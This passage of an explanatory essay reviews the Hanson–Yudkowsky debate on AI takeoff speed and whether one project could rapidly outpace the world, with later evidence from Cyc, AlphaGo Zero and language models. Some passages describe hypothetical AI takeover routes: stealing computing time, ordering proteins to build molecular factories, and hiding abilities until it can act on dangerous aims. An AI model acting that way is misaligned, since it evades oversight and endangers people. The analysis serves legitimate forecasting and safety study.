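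Hanson tried to test this against history. If improvements to the searcher matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with them. He listed five landmark events in the fossil record and found that perhaps two were improvements of this kind. In human history, writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but it is very unlikely to have caused it, because few people could write and what they wrote did little to help grow crops.

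Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed such a simple rule. He said an ordinary invention could have enormous effects by opening up new possibilities, and that improvements to the search were rare in nature because evolution keeps only what helps within a generation or two. He argued that history had accelerated this much without recursion, meaning without a searcher that redesigns itself, so adding recursion should produce much more acceleration. This answers Hanson's counterexamples but makes the theory harder to check. Yudkowsky accepted that his theory could support only loose, qualitative predictions, and whether to trust such predictions over past trends became a separate dispute.

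### Why chimpanzees fell behind

The human brain was Yudkowsky's main example of a search that suddenly got much better. In "Surprised by Brains" he imagined a believer and a sceptic arguing about what the first humans might achieve. The sceptic's case sounds sensible but turned out to be wrong. He points out that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without making anything as impressive as a dividing cell. He also argues that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with humans, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas, and the two species should advance together.

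Hanson accepted the facts but drew a different lesson from them. Useful genes don't pass easily between species, so chimpanzees had no way to copy whatever had improved the human brain. Humans also spread innovations through imitation and conversation, so the first person to have one has gained a much smaller advantage. Hanson asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from spreading to the others.

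Yudkowsky answered that the improvements would be in the AI's "brainware", and that a person can't take a better cortical algorithm off the shelf and install it. That explains why humans would fall behind, but Hanson was asking about other AIs, which presumably could install it. Yudkowsky had given a partial answer a week earlier, remarking that competitors with very different designs would be less likely to share standards. If every laboratory's AI worked on different principles, an improvement to one might be useless to the rest. Hanson called this the key point and said he was still waiting for a clear argument on it.

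### Sources of sudden jumps

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, posted on 24 November 2008, and a sequel the next day, Yudkowsky gave five reasons to expect jumps in an AI's abilities. One is the cascade, in which one improvement leads to others of a different kind. Farming, for example, produced surpluses that supported full-time specialists, and it also led to trade and so to records of debts, which led to writing. Another is insight, a piece of abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Hanson agreed that such insights exist but thought that a few have wide scope and a great many have little.

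Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor as an example of a cycle, a process whose output becomes its input. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in Chicago in 1942 by piling up layers of uranium and graphite. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The reaction dies away if each split causes an average of 0.9994 further splits, but grows without limit at 1.0006, and in Fermi's reactor the neutron count doubled every two minutes. One more layer could make that difference, even though someone who had watched the earlier layers go on without trouble might have expected nothing new from it.

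Recursion was the hardest of the five to illustrate, and the gains dwindled in both of Yudkowsky's main examples. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run it on itself. If the first pass makes it 20% faster and each later gain is a fifth of the one before, the total rises to 24%, then to 24.8%, and never gets past 25%. His other example, EURISKO, was a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, with rules for solving problems and other rules that could invent and change rules, including themselves. It became champion at a space-war game called Traveller without having played a human before, but its improvements to itself soon stopped producing further improvements.

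Yudkowsky's explanation was that EURISKO had no insight, so it was searching half blindly. Lenat himself believed that what machines lacked most was knowledge, and he had moved on to Cyc, a giant database of common-sense facts that his staff entered mostly by hand. Hanson found Lenat's explanation quite plausible and complained that Yudkowsky had ignored it. If Lenat was right, an AI couldn't get far just by rewriting its own code. It would also need an enormous stock of knowledge, which is hard for one small project to gather in secret.

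The last source of jumps was "magic", Yudkowsky's name for whatever a smarter mind would think of that we can't. Victorians who tried to imagine the future came up with flying machines but not nanotechnology. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that progress is limited to what we can imagine. But it is weak evidence for foom, because a surprise could just as well be an obstacle.

### What reinvested intelligence returns

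Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated his case as a question about returns on investment. If an AI uses its thinking to improve its own thinking, through faster hardware or better algorithms, how much more thinking does it gain, and how much more does it gain when it reinvests that? He described three broad possibilities, using the reactor as a rough analogy.

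If the returns are poor, the result is a "fizzle". For many problems in computer science, performance improves only with the logarithm of the effort. An AI that put in a million units of work would get back about 14, and reinvesting those 14 would add roughly one hundred-thousandth of a unit. It might be possible to build machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann but not worth doing so, because most of the easy discoveries would be gone.

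If the returns are just good enough to sustain growth, the result is a "combustion". AI would take over more and more of the world's mental work, and the whole economy's growth rate would rise as it did. Each AI would contribute only a small part of the total. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

Much higher returns would produce the "explosion", which is what Yudkowsky himself expected. He again drew his evidence from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*. That suggests that improving a mind does not become drastically harder as the mind gets better. Humans also built up science and industry without being able to reinvest any of the proceeds in bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI could make that kind of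 investment.

How quickly the returns come back also matters. About 0.6% of the neutrons in a reactor arrive late, and Fermi's reactor was slow enough to control because it needed these late ones to keep going. If it had reached 1.0006 on the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that needed new chip factories for each improvement would be like the controllable reactor. Yudkowsky imagined one that could become much more capable before it had to build anything, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on other people's computers.

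A simple equation shows how much depends on the returns. Let I stand for a system's intelligence and suppose that it improves at the rate

dI/dt = I^k

where k measures how strongly present intelligence speeds up further gains. (This k is an exponent and differs from the reactor's multiplication factor. Here growth continues even when k is below 1.) Starting from I = 1, the solutions are

- for k = 0.5, I = (1 + t/2)²
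- for k = 1, I = e^t
- for k = 1.5, I = 1/(1 − t/2)²

| Time | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

The three systems are close together at first. At time 1, the fastest has less than twice the intelligence of the slowest. The equation for k = 1.5 breaks down at time 2, where I becomes infinite, though in reality some physical limit would intervene before then. A forecaster with only early measurements, which would contain the usual errors, would struggle to tell which curve the system was on.

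### Who gets the lead?

The equation doesn't specify whether I describes a single machine or a whole economy. Hanson focused on this gap in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He granted that better software could make it easier to write still better software. But if that feedback works nearly as well for everyone else, it gives one project little advantage over the rest of the world. A project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it would have nothing to sell and would lose the income that pays for growth.

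Some arithmetic shows what he found implausible. A project with one ten-thousandth of the world's capacity for improving software would have to double its capacity about 13 times relative to everyone else's to match them combined, since 2¹³ is 8,192. Doing that in eight weeks would take one relative doubling about every four days. If the rest of the world were doubling every month, the project would have to double every 3.7 days. A project that doubled every two weeks while the world doubled every month would have an advantage that would look overwhelming in ordinary business, but it would still need nearly a year to catch up, and its rivals could spend that time copying it.

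High returns alone don't help a small project either. If the project and the rest of the world are on the same k = 1.5 curve and each grows only from its own capacity, the world, starting at 1, reaches the breakdown at time 2, while the project, starting at 1/10,000, reaches it at time 200. Whoever is already biggest has the advantage when returns increase with size, so foom requires the project to be on a better curve than everyone else.

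Yudkowsky believed that it would be, because the rest of the world runs on human brains that no one can rewrite. This is a good answer if only one project has a self-improving AI, but a much weaker one if several laboratories have similar systems or the first laboratory sells access to its own. He could also object to using the world's capacity for improving software as the threshold. In the scenario he sketched in 2013, the AI designs proteins, orders them from commercial laboratories and uses them to build molecular factories. An AI that could do this might become impossible to catch up with before it reached that threshold.

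Hanson doubted that one project could get onto a better curve because he took intelligence to be an average of abilities at many tasks, each of which depends on many separate pieces of mental machinery. He argued that a system much better than the rest of the world at innovation would need better versions of thousands of these pieces. In nine years of AI research, he had never seen the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. He had left the field twenty years earlier, though, so his experience was of AI in the 1980s and early 1990s.

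In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says he might change his mind if shown examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. Evidence of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains would particularly influence him. Yudkowsky had argued from the same comparison in 2008, attributing the difference between humans and chimpanzees to a few million years of changes to the brain. Hanson gave more weight to culture. He thought the brains were not that different, but different enough to let humans pass on what they learned.

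## Can two informed people reasonably keep such different forecasts?

By the end of 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing for ten years and accepted most of the same facts, yet their estimates of the chance of a sudden local takeoff seemed to differ at least tenfold. Much of the gap came from a disagreement about which of two methods to trust when nothing quite like the event has happened before. An outside view relies on how similar past cases turned out, while an inside view relies on a model of the causes at work in the particular case.

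### Reasoning from causes

In his post "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky argued that the right method depends on the kind of problem. Where every part of a problem behaves predictably, calculation can give an outcome nobody has seen before, as when engineers plotted the first Moon rocket's course before its launch. Where a problem resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be too optimistic, as with estimates of how long a project will take, he recommended the outside view, with no adjustments for why this time will be different. But sometimes the underlying causes have changed, so the old cases come from a different process and exact calculation is impossible. He thought the best anyone can do then is a "weak" inside view, which means picturing the causes and drawing only loose conclusions, on points where the support falls heavily on one side.

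His example was Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power. In 2008 he wouldn't have bet against anyone who extended the trend to 2015. He saw extending it past the arrival of superintelligence differently, because its pace depends partly on how fast human engineers think. If minds running a million times faster took over the work, progress should speed up, though he declined to say by how much or whether it would still be exponential.

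This method leaves a lot unpredicted, including dates. Yudkowsky used to quote the year in which computers would match the brain's hardware, but he stopped when he decided that the amount of hardware a mind needs depends on how well it is designed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used Moore's law to forecast the computing power available in 2008, and Yudkowsky thought the forecast was roughly right. But it didn't establish how much computing power a human-level mind needs, and Yudkowsky suspected that a good enough design might run on a desktop computer from 1996. So someone who gives a precise early date for AGI must have added something to this kind of reasoning.

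Yudkowsky also wondered how the weak inside view, the method he was recommending, had done in the past when it conflicted with trend extrapolation. He couldn't think of a case, though he allowed that he might not know enough history.

### Concepts with a history of use

In "Setting the Stage," Hanson described his style as applying standard methods to unusual topics. He took at face value both the visible progress in hand-coded AI and the opinion of most older AI researchers that success was many decades off. To reason about takeoff, he used concepts from the economics of growth. He complained that Yudkowsky relied on concepts Yudkowsky had developed himself, which few other analysts had adopted and nobody had tried on a wide range of cases.

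Yudkowsky had dismissed comparisons between AI and earlier economic changes as superficial. Hanson replied, in "Abstraction, Not Analogy", that no feature of a thing is deep or superficial in itself. A hammer's weight and length matter when judging how hard it hits, but someone hanging it on a wall cares about its colour and texture. Likewise, a designed mind could differ from a factory in many ways and still resemble it in the features that determine growth.

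"Test Near, Apply Far" adds a rule for choosing concepts. New concepts are very easy to invent, so forecasters should test them on many cases with known answers before applying them to distant events. Similarly, someone who thinks an unknown kind of matter fills the empty regions of the universe should ask where to find or make some nearby.

Yudkowsky asked how that rule would have worked for the arrival of human intelligence, using only concepts that someone could have tested beforehand. Hanson admitted that observers who knew only Earth's history up to then might not have had enough to do a decent job. So a rule that usually works well could fail on the sort of event they were discussing. But this doesn't show that Yudkowsky's concepts were right, since those observers could also have invented many untested theories, nearly all of them wrong.

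It is also unclear how much Hanson's own concepts had been tested for this purpose. Yudkowsky compared Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers to a simple model of his own, in which researchers run on the computers they are improving. Both models were new, and he thought most economists would reject them because they predicted a world so unlike the present one. Hanson answered that thousands of specialists had spent decades testing models of growth and were the best judges. Yudkowsky pointed out that all their experience was with economies run by humans. Decades of research can support the parts of a growth model without showing that the model still works when output doubles every month.

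### One event, three reference classes

An outside view needs a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. Any event belongs to many such sets, and the choice among them can greatly change a forecast, for example of what the decade after the first human-level AI will be like.

| Human-level AI as | Past cases | Forecast for the decade |
|---|---|---|
| New software | Engelbart's tools, EURISKO | A useful product that others soon copy, with no visible effect on world growth |
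| A general-purpose technology | Steam, electricity, computers | Gradual adoption and somewhat faster growth |
| A growth transition | Human origins, farming, industry | World output doubling every few months or faster |

AI can reasonably be classed with other software, with electricity, or with the growth transitions, which Hanson preferred. No single team's new software tools have ever taken over the world. Electricity, like AI, has uses in nearly every industry. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors did not drive half the machinery in American factories until about 1920, partly because owners had to reorganise the factories around them.

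The choice of reference class affects dates too. Hanson wrote that past transitions suggested the world was perhaps overdue for another, and would be substantially overdue in a century. With the doubling times given earlier, the hunting era lasted about two million years, or 8 doublings, and the farming era about ten thousand years, or 11. The industrial era has already lasted roughly two hundred years, or 13 doublings of fifteen years each. Two completed eras are a tiny sample, but they point to a fairly early date. Hanson's estimate of at least a century was based on progress in AI research and left out brain emulation, so on its own it gives a very different idea of his timeline.

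Yudkowsky objected that grouping brains, farming, industry and AI together comes close to assuming the conclusion. He thought that any such grouping depends on prior reasoning about causes, and so on the inside view. Hanson's defence seems to confirm this, because it relies on a claim about what causes growth. He chose growth transitions because Yudkowsky's scenario involved a largely self-contained system whose capacity depends on its knowledge, and which speeds up when a new kind of feedback begins. Both men were therefore mixing inside and outside views, though Hanson relied much less on his causal reasoning than Yudkowsky did.

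### "I'll believe it when I see it"

The economist Bryan Caplan gave even less weight to untested causes. Writing at Econlib (2013), an economics website, he agreed with Hanson that superintelligence would arrive gradually if it came at all, but was surprised that Hanson found it even plausible. He argued that observation is a better guide than imagination, and that people with high IQs don't generally get smarter as they age, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence. He added that real self-reinforcing processes eventually level off.

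Several readers replied that clever people can't rewrite their own brains, whereas a machine might be able to rewrite its own code. If so, Caplan's observations are accurate but come from cases without the ability in dispute. Both views predict that ordinary adults won't redesign themselves, so the fact that they don't is almost no evidence for either. His point about levelling off is harder to dismiss, because it covers self-reinforcing processes of every kind, but we can't infer from it where the improvement would stop, which could be far above human ability.

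One reader asked whether Caplan would have said the same about the first atomic bomb. Physicists could predict the bomb because they had measured what happens when a uranium nucleus splits. Yudkowsky himself wrote that causal reasoning can cover something wholly new if its parts are similar enough to things we have already observed. In 2008 nobody had measured how much an AI's improvements to itself would help it make further improvements, so the comparison helps Yudkowsky less than it seems to. Caplan was right that an observation was missing, but that doesn't show that the returns to self-improvement would be low.

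### A theorem about agreeing to disagree

Even if nobody could settle the argument over method, each man knew that an intelligent, well-informed person had considered the same question and reached a very different answer. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners could not keep disagreeing in that situation.

The theorem concerns two people with a common prior, meaning that they would give the same probabilities if they had the same information. Each then learns something privately, updates by Bayes's rule and estimates the chance of the same event. The two estimates must be equal if they are common knowledge, meaning that each person knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

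In another example, Marta and Joel both start out believing that AGI will arrive in one of the nine years from 2031 to 2039, all equally likely. They want to know the chance that it comes in 2033 or 2034. A reliable source tells Marta whether it falls in 2031–33, 2034–36 or 2037–39. Another tells Joel whether it falls in 2031–34, 2035–38 or 2039. Each knows the other's three possible periods but not which one the other was told.

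The true date is 2031, so Marta hears "2031–33" and puts the chance at 1/3, while Joel hears "2031–34" and puts it at 2/4, or 1/2.

1. Marta announces 1/3. She would have said the same if she had heard "2034–36", so Joel can rule out only 2037–39, which he has already excluded. He stays at 1/2.
2. Joel announces 1/2. This tells Marta that the date is no later than 2034, since otherwise he would have said zero. She knew that already and stays at 1/3.
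3. Marta announces 1/3 again. If she had heard "2034–36", Joel's answer would have left her with 2034 alone, and she would now be certain. Joel can therefore rule out 2034, and he moves to 1/3.

Marta and Joel now agree, though neither has revealed what the source said. Marta changed Joel's mind just by repeating her forecast, because her sticking to it was evidence.

According to *Agreeing to disagree politically*, the theorem depends on a kind of epistemic impartiality. Marta and Joel are impartial in this way, since neither gives their own estimate extra weight just because it is theirs.

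### Honest disagreement

Real people are not ideal reasoners, but *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) argues that the theorem still holds without most of its assumptions. For example, if there is only a small chance that two people have misunderstood each other, their estimates should differ only slightly. Similar results hold for people who make mistakes in their calculations but are trying to reason well.

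When two truth-seekers with a common prior exchange estimates, neither should be able to predict whether the other's next estimate will be higher or lower than their own last one. Hanson and Yudkowsky fail this test badly, because either could have predicted this at any point in their debate.

Cowen and Hanson can't drop the assumption of a common prior, which means that people with the same information would reach the same conclusions. If two people have different priors, they can disagree forever without breaking any rule of probability. Some theorists think different priors are always irrational, and others think they never are. Cowen and Hanson avoid that dispute by asking whether people meet the standards they apply to everyone else. They call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because people fail to meet those standards.

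Cowen and Hanson suspect that disagreements persist mainly because people believe they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People readily criticise this kind of self-flattery in others, yet it could sustain disagreements on almost any subject. Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest in this sense, although the people involved are deceiving themselves rather than lying. They add that scientists who are too optimistic about their own projects may work harder and so advance knowledge, which suggests that a field could gain from having stubborn members with unusual forecasts.

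This explains ordinary disagreements, but it doesn't show whether one party to a particular dispute reasons better. Learning the theory doesn't seem to end disagreement either, since Cowen and Hanson remark that people who know it still disagree frequently. Hanson and Yudkowsky are an example. Cowen and Hanson thank Yudkowsky in the paper for his comments, and during the 2008 debate he described himself and Hanson as people who knew that disagreement "is not allowed".

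In "The Mechanics of Disagreement", a post from near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky located the trouble in how far each person trusts the other's reasoning. A version of his example shows how this works. Marta and Joel have separate evidence about whether a hidden coin landed heads. Marta rates hers at 4 to 1 in favour and announces 80%. Joel replies with 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. If he accepted her rating, his own evidence must be 1 to 12 against heads, and she should move to 25% too. But perhaps he thinks she overrates her evidence and counts it as only 2 to 1. Then his own evidence is just 1 to 6 against. If Marta sticks to her rating, the combined odds are

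4 × 1/6 = 4 : 6, or 40%.

They now differ by 15 percentage points and can only argue about how good Marta is at judging evidence. Yudkowsky thought that arguments of this sort soon turn into amateur psychology. He listed three reasons someone might give for refusing to change their mind: the other person's arguments are clearly flawed, they have clearly ignored one's own, or they are clearly overconfident. He noted that creationists use all three against scientists.

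In "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky tried to explain why he and Hanson disagreed. He suspected that Hanson had reasons for rejecting his conclusions beyond their reliance on untested concepts. His own main objection was that Hanson treated future minds as much like people but cheaper to make, and never considered what would happen if someone redesigned their inner workings. Hanson replied that any model of minds must leave out detail to be useful for forecasting world trends.

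### What a peer's opinion is worth

Philosophers usually discuss this problem in terms of epistemic peers, people with about the same information and competence on a question. In a 2007 paper, David Christensen imagined friends dividing a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and another, equally good at arithmetic, gets $45. It seems wrong for either to stay confident, even if one of them did the sum correctly. Adam Elga generalized this idea the same year as the equal-weight view. Under this view, people should treat a peer as no less likely than themselves to be right, and should judge this without relying on the disputed reasoning.

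Giving the two estimates in the takeoff debate equal weight would produce a shared forecast somewhere between 1% and 10%, but philosophers who favor equal weight may still disagree about how to average them. The mean of the two probabilities is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds is about 1 to 30, or 3.2%.

Elga also saw that his view requires people to adjust their opinions less in broad disputes than in narrow ones. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, so neither may have regarded the other as a peer in the first place. The same could apply to Hanson and Yudkowsky, who also disagreed about brain emulation, the value of Lenat's database of common sense and whether economists' experience was relevant. Each could cite those disputes as grounds for giving the other less than equal weight on takeoff. This reasoning is convenient, because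 it lets people discount each other's opinions more when they disagree about more questions.

Thomas Kelly objected that the equal-weight view ignores how well each person has reasoned. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance, and one forecaster says 10% while a usually reliable peer makes a mistake and says 60%. Equal weight would move both to 35%. Kelly thinks the original evidence counts as well as the peer's opinion, so the forecaster who got it right should move less. That seems correct about what each person has reason to believe, but it gives little practical help because the forecaster who made the mistake also thinks the evidence supports their forecast.

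Yudkowsky answered this most fully in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which attacks what he called modest epistemology, the habit of distrusting one's own reasoning whenever it conflicts with the consensus or with an outside view. He thought that whether to defer should depend on how well a system corrects its errors. The market's price for a widely traded stock is very hard to beat, because anyone who knew better could profit by trading on it. But for years, he argued, the Bank of Japan kept money too tight, as some economists were saying publicly. Its governors suffered little personally for a mistake, and outsiders who saw it had no way to profit by correcting it.

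The contrast is useful, although the Japanese case is a single success chosen by the person who claims it. By this standard, there was little reason to defer to any consensus about takeoff in 2008, since nobody stood to gain much by correcting a bad forecast. But nothing was correcting Yudkowsky's errors either. To counter overconfidence, he proposed making many predictions on questions that would be settled soon and learning from the results, which is close to what Hanson had recommended in "Test Near, Apply Far".

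### Who could judge?

It is hard to say whether Hanson and Yudkowsky were peers on this question. They had much the same information, since each had read the other's arguments, but their expertise was in different fields. Hanson had been a computer researcher and knew the literature on economic growth, while Yudkowsky had spent his career thinking about how minds of other designs might work. Ranking them would require deciding which kind of knowledge matters more for forecasting takeoff, and that was much of what they were arguing about.

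Hanson and Yudkowsky briefly looked for a referee. Yudkowsky suggested James Miller, an economist who had written a guest post for the debate. Hanson doubted that Miller had done much work on growth and proposed Garrett Jones, a colleague who specialised in intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson and Jones had already discussed the subject, and added that he wouldn't propose an AI researcher whose opinions he had influenced. Jones had read Hanson's growth paper and liked it. Yudkowsky also doubted that experts whose experience was entirely of humans would have allowed for minds unlike ours. Perhaps nobody both knew enough to judge and had no stake in either method.

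Without a judge, each had some reason to keep his own forecast, but the size of the remaining gap is harder to defend. Suppose that each gives his own estimate a weight of 70% and the other's 30%. The results are

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 1% = 7.3%

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%

A tenfold difference shrinks to a twofold one, even though each forecaster still gives their own forecast much more weight than the other's. If their original figures already allowed for the other's opinion, this adjustment would count that opinion twice. But they could still be ten times apart after that allowance only if each gave the other's judgement almost no weight.

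## What have events since 2008 shown about the takeoff debate?

Events since 2008 haven't settled the debate as a whole, because no AI project has overtaken the rest of the world and world output still takes more than twenty years to double. But Hanson and Yudkowsky each relied on smaller claims about how machines would learn, what they would cost to build and how quickly rivals would catch up, and there is now evidence on several of these. It favours Yudkowsky on how machines learn, and Hanson on whether one project can leave the others behind, at least at the present pace of progress.

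### Knowledge entered by hand

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc, a database of common-sense facts. Lenat planned for people to enter knowledge by hand until the system had enough to read and learn on its own. Hanson defended the project. He expected that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat said, serious AI projects would import Cyc's contents, because no other source was nearly as large and well organised.

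A reader asked whether an AI might ignore Cyc and go straight to Wikipedia and the open web. Hanson answered that machines able to use Cyc should be feasible well before machines able to use ordinary human writing.

The opposite happened. Cyc had produced no general AI after about forty years. Developers built large language models without it, by training them to predict the next word in enormous quantities of ordinary text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate, answer questions and write simple programs after seeing a few examples, though nobody had trained it specifically for those tasks.

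This is the clearest failed prediction on Hanson's side, but Lenat was right about the need for a vast stock of knowledge. Language models are useless without one, and GPT-3's training text contained hundreds of billions of word fragments. The models only partly fit Yudkowsky's claim that a system that can generate knowledge from general principles beats one that people have told a lot of facts. They learn without hand-coding, but they learn from what people have written, and they are opaque neural networks, unlike the elegant mathematical methods he was praising at the time.

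### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In October 2017 the company announced AlphaGo Zero, a stronger version that learned by playing against itself, without human games or features designed by experts. It surpassed human players after three days. DeepMind had also simplified the design, replacing two neural networks with one.

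Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. He understood Hanson to hold that accumulated human knowledge and a market full of specialised components should stop a single laboratory from racing ahead. But DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and built a stronger player, using few components from anyone else. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far beyond human level. Because they had done this without redesigning themselves, he concluded that something resembling foom might not require self-improvement.

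Hanson replied that computers have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. In his experience, most software problems need complicated combinations of such tools, and managing the complexity is usually harder than finding the right few tools. In 2016, after the first AlphaGo, he had similarly argued that a program with human-level ability across the economy would be closer in scope to a nation than to a firm's product, and that nations grow more steadily than firms because they combine a great many small innovations. He challenged believers in foom to collect data on software projects and show that some class of AI innovations was unusually large and general.

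Yudkowsky admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo, and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He took this as a sign that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own view was. His inference has some merit, but since he bet against the result, it can't have been very probable on his view either. If his view gave it a 20% chance and Hanson's gave it 10%, the likelihood ratio is only 2. Neither man had written down such numbers beforehand.

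It is also unclear how surprising AlphaGo was to other people. Yudkowsky later recalled that superforecasters had given it a 20% chance against Lee. Someone who checked found that forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave it 65% the day before the match, and those on Metaculus gave it 64%. But by then DeepMind had announced an earlier win over the European champion, so these forecasts don't show what people would have predicted a year before.

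In his 2017 reply, Hanson also said that stronger evidence would come from seeing how complex the strongest broad systems turned out to be, even if they were far below human level. Language models have since provided some of that evidence. A few years later, Kokotajlo commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple, standard design with plenty of computing power had beaten many kinds of specialised programs without extra training for each task. This is stronger evidence against Hanson's view than AlphaGo Zero was, because language models cover a wide range of work and Go is only one game. Hanson could answer that companies add search tools, memory and a great deal of task-specific training to the basic model before it becomes a useful product. Even so, the core of these systems is much simpler than one would expect from his view.

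In September 2021 Yudkowsky conceded that deep learning, the method behind all these programs, had scaled and generalised "much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued for in the debate. He gave this as a reason to think that reality can be more extreme than the part of his argument he was sure of. But the gains are also awkward for him, because engineers got them by training larger networks on more data, and the networks did not rewrite their own code. AI has also been broadly useful for years while still falling short of people in important ways, and his 2008 argument gave little reason to expect that.

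### Brain emulation and the cost of the frontier

Hanson's forecast of two to six decades for whole brain emulation covers 2028 to 2068, so it hasn't failed yet. But he seems to have been wrong to expect emulation before hand-coded AI. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and getting from a wiring map to a working emulation would still take much more work. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out, machine learning has advanced much faster than emulation, which makes Hanson's detailed scenario less relevant.

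Yudkowsky had expected AI to come first, but his guess that a 1996 desktop computer might be enough for it implied that a small group with the right insights could build it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. Even at the lower rate, it would grow more than 250 million times over fourteen years. Frontier laboratories doubled or tripled their staff each year from 2023 to 2025. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years.

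None of this rules out an AI design that needs little computing power. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of about 700 in seven years. A small group can therefore repeat old achievements cheaply, but it can't easily get to the frontier first.

The expense of AI development supports Hanson's case because a project that needs billions of dollars has to persuade investors or find customers, which makes secrecy difficult. But it also counts against his expectation that ownership of the change would be widely spread, since only a few companies can afford to compete.

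### How long a lead lasts

Hanson expected leaks to keep a leader from getting far ahead, while Yudkowsky thought rivals' designs might be too different for copying to help much.

AlphaGo Zero provided an early test. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that if nobody else could build such a program, the reason was either Google's specialised chips or DeepMind's unusual skill at applying ideas that were already public. Less than seven months later, researchers at Facebook released an open-source program based on DeepMind's published method, and it won all 14 of its games against leading professionals.

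Nearly all leading language models use some form of the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Because the laboratories' systems are so alike, an idea that improves one can often improve the others. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download and which roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming tests. The success of one simple, general design supports Yudkowsky's view of how machines learn, but that success also made it easier for rivals to stay close, as Hanson expected.

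In 2021 Christiano told Yudkowsky that he overestimated DeepMind's advantage over the rest of the field and would make bad forecasts about where progress would come from. Christiano seems to have been right about the advantage. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have since produced many of the most important advances in language models.

Two things limit what we can infer from this. Companies don't release everything they have, so public models may understate a leader's real advantage. How much a delay matters also depends on how fast AI is improving. A four-month lead is one doubling if AI ability doubles every four months. If it doubles every week, the same lead is about 17 doublings, which makes the leader more than 100,000 times as capable by whatever measure is doubling. The case for Hanson's side depends on rivals copying faster as progress speeds up, and nobody has yet been able to observe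 whether they would.

### Christiano's version of gradual takeoff

Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" based the gradual view on machine learning instead of emulation, which had come to look less likely. He argued that a less capable version of something is usually easier to build, and that a slightly less capable AGI would have nearly as much impact. He concluded that AI should transform the world well before anyone has a system that could take it over. He thought history mostly fit this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

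His test, a full four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, belongs to a longer series. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and so on. Two invented growth paths show how the test works:

| Growth in world output | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total after 4 years | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 10% | 15% | 20% | 35% | 2.05 times | 100% |
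| Path B | 3% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 1.55 times | 100% |

Path A is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition and Path B is a fast one, even though people living through Path B would have seen growth rise steeply for two years before the doubling. The definition is useful because anyone can check afterwards whether it was met, but its sharp cutoff can put similar outcomes in different categories.

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff in a series of exchanges in 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that a powerful system would have slightly worse predecessors but denied that they would matter much. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes, for example, weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He also thought regulation would keep many intermediate systems out of the economy. Self-driving cars might work a few years before the world ended but still not be allowed on the roads. And an AI with dangerous aims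 might hide its abilities until it could act on those aims, so measured progress would look flat just before the jump.

They also returned to chimpanzees and humans, the example Yudkowsky had used against Hanson. Christiano argued that the jump in ability happened because evolution had not been selecting for science or technology, and so had not made simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at both. AI companies, he said, want useful machines and would adopt such improvements as soon as they found them. Yudkowsky replied that evolution wasn't selecting for nuclear engineering in humans either, yet a brain that had evolved for making hand axes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough for it. In his view, this shows that a small change in design can produce ability in many fields at once.

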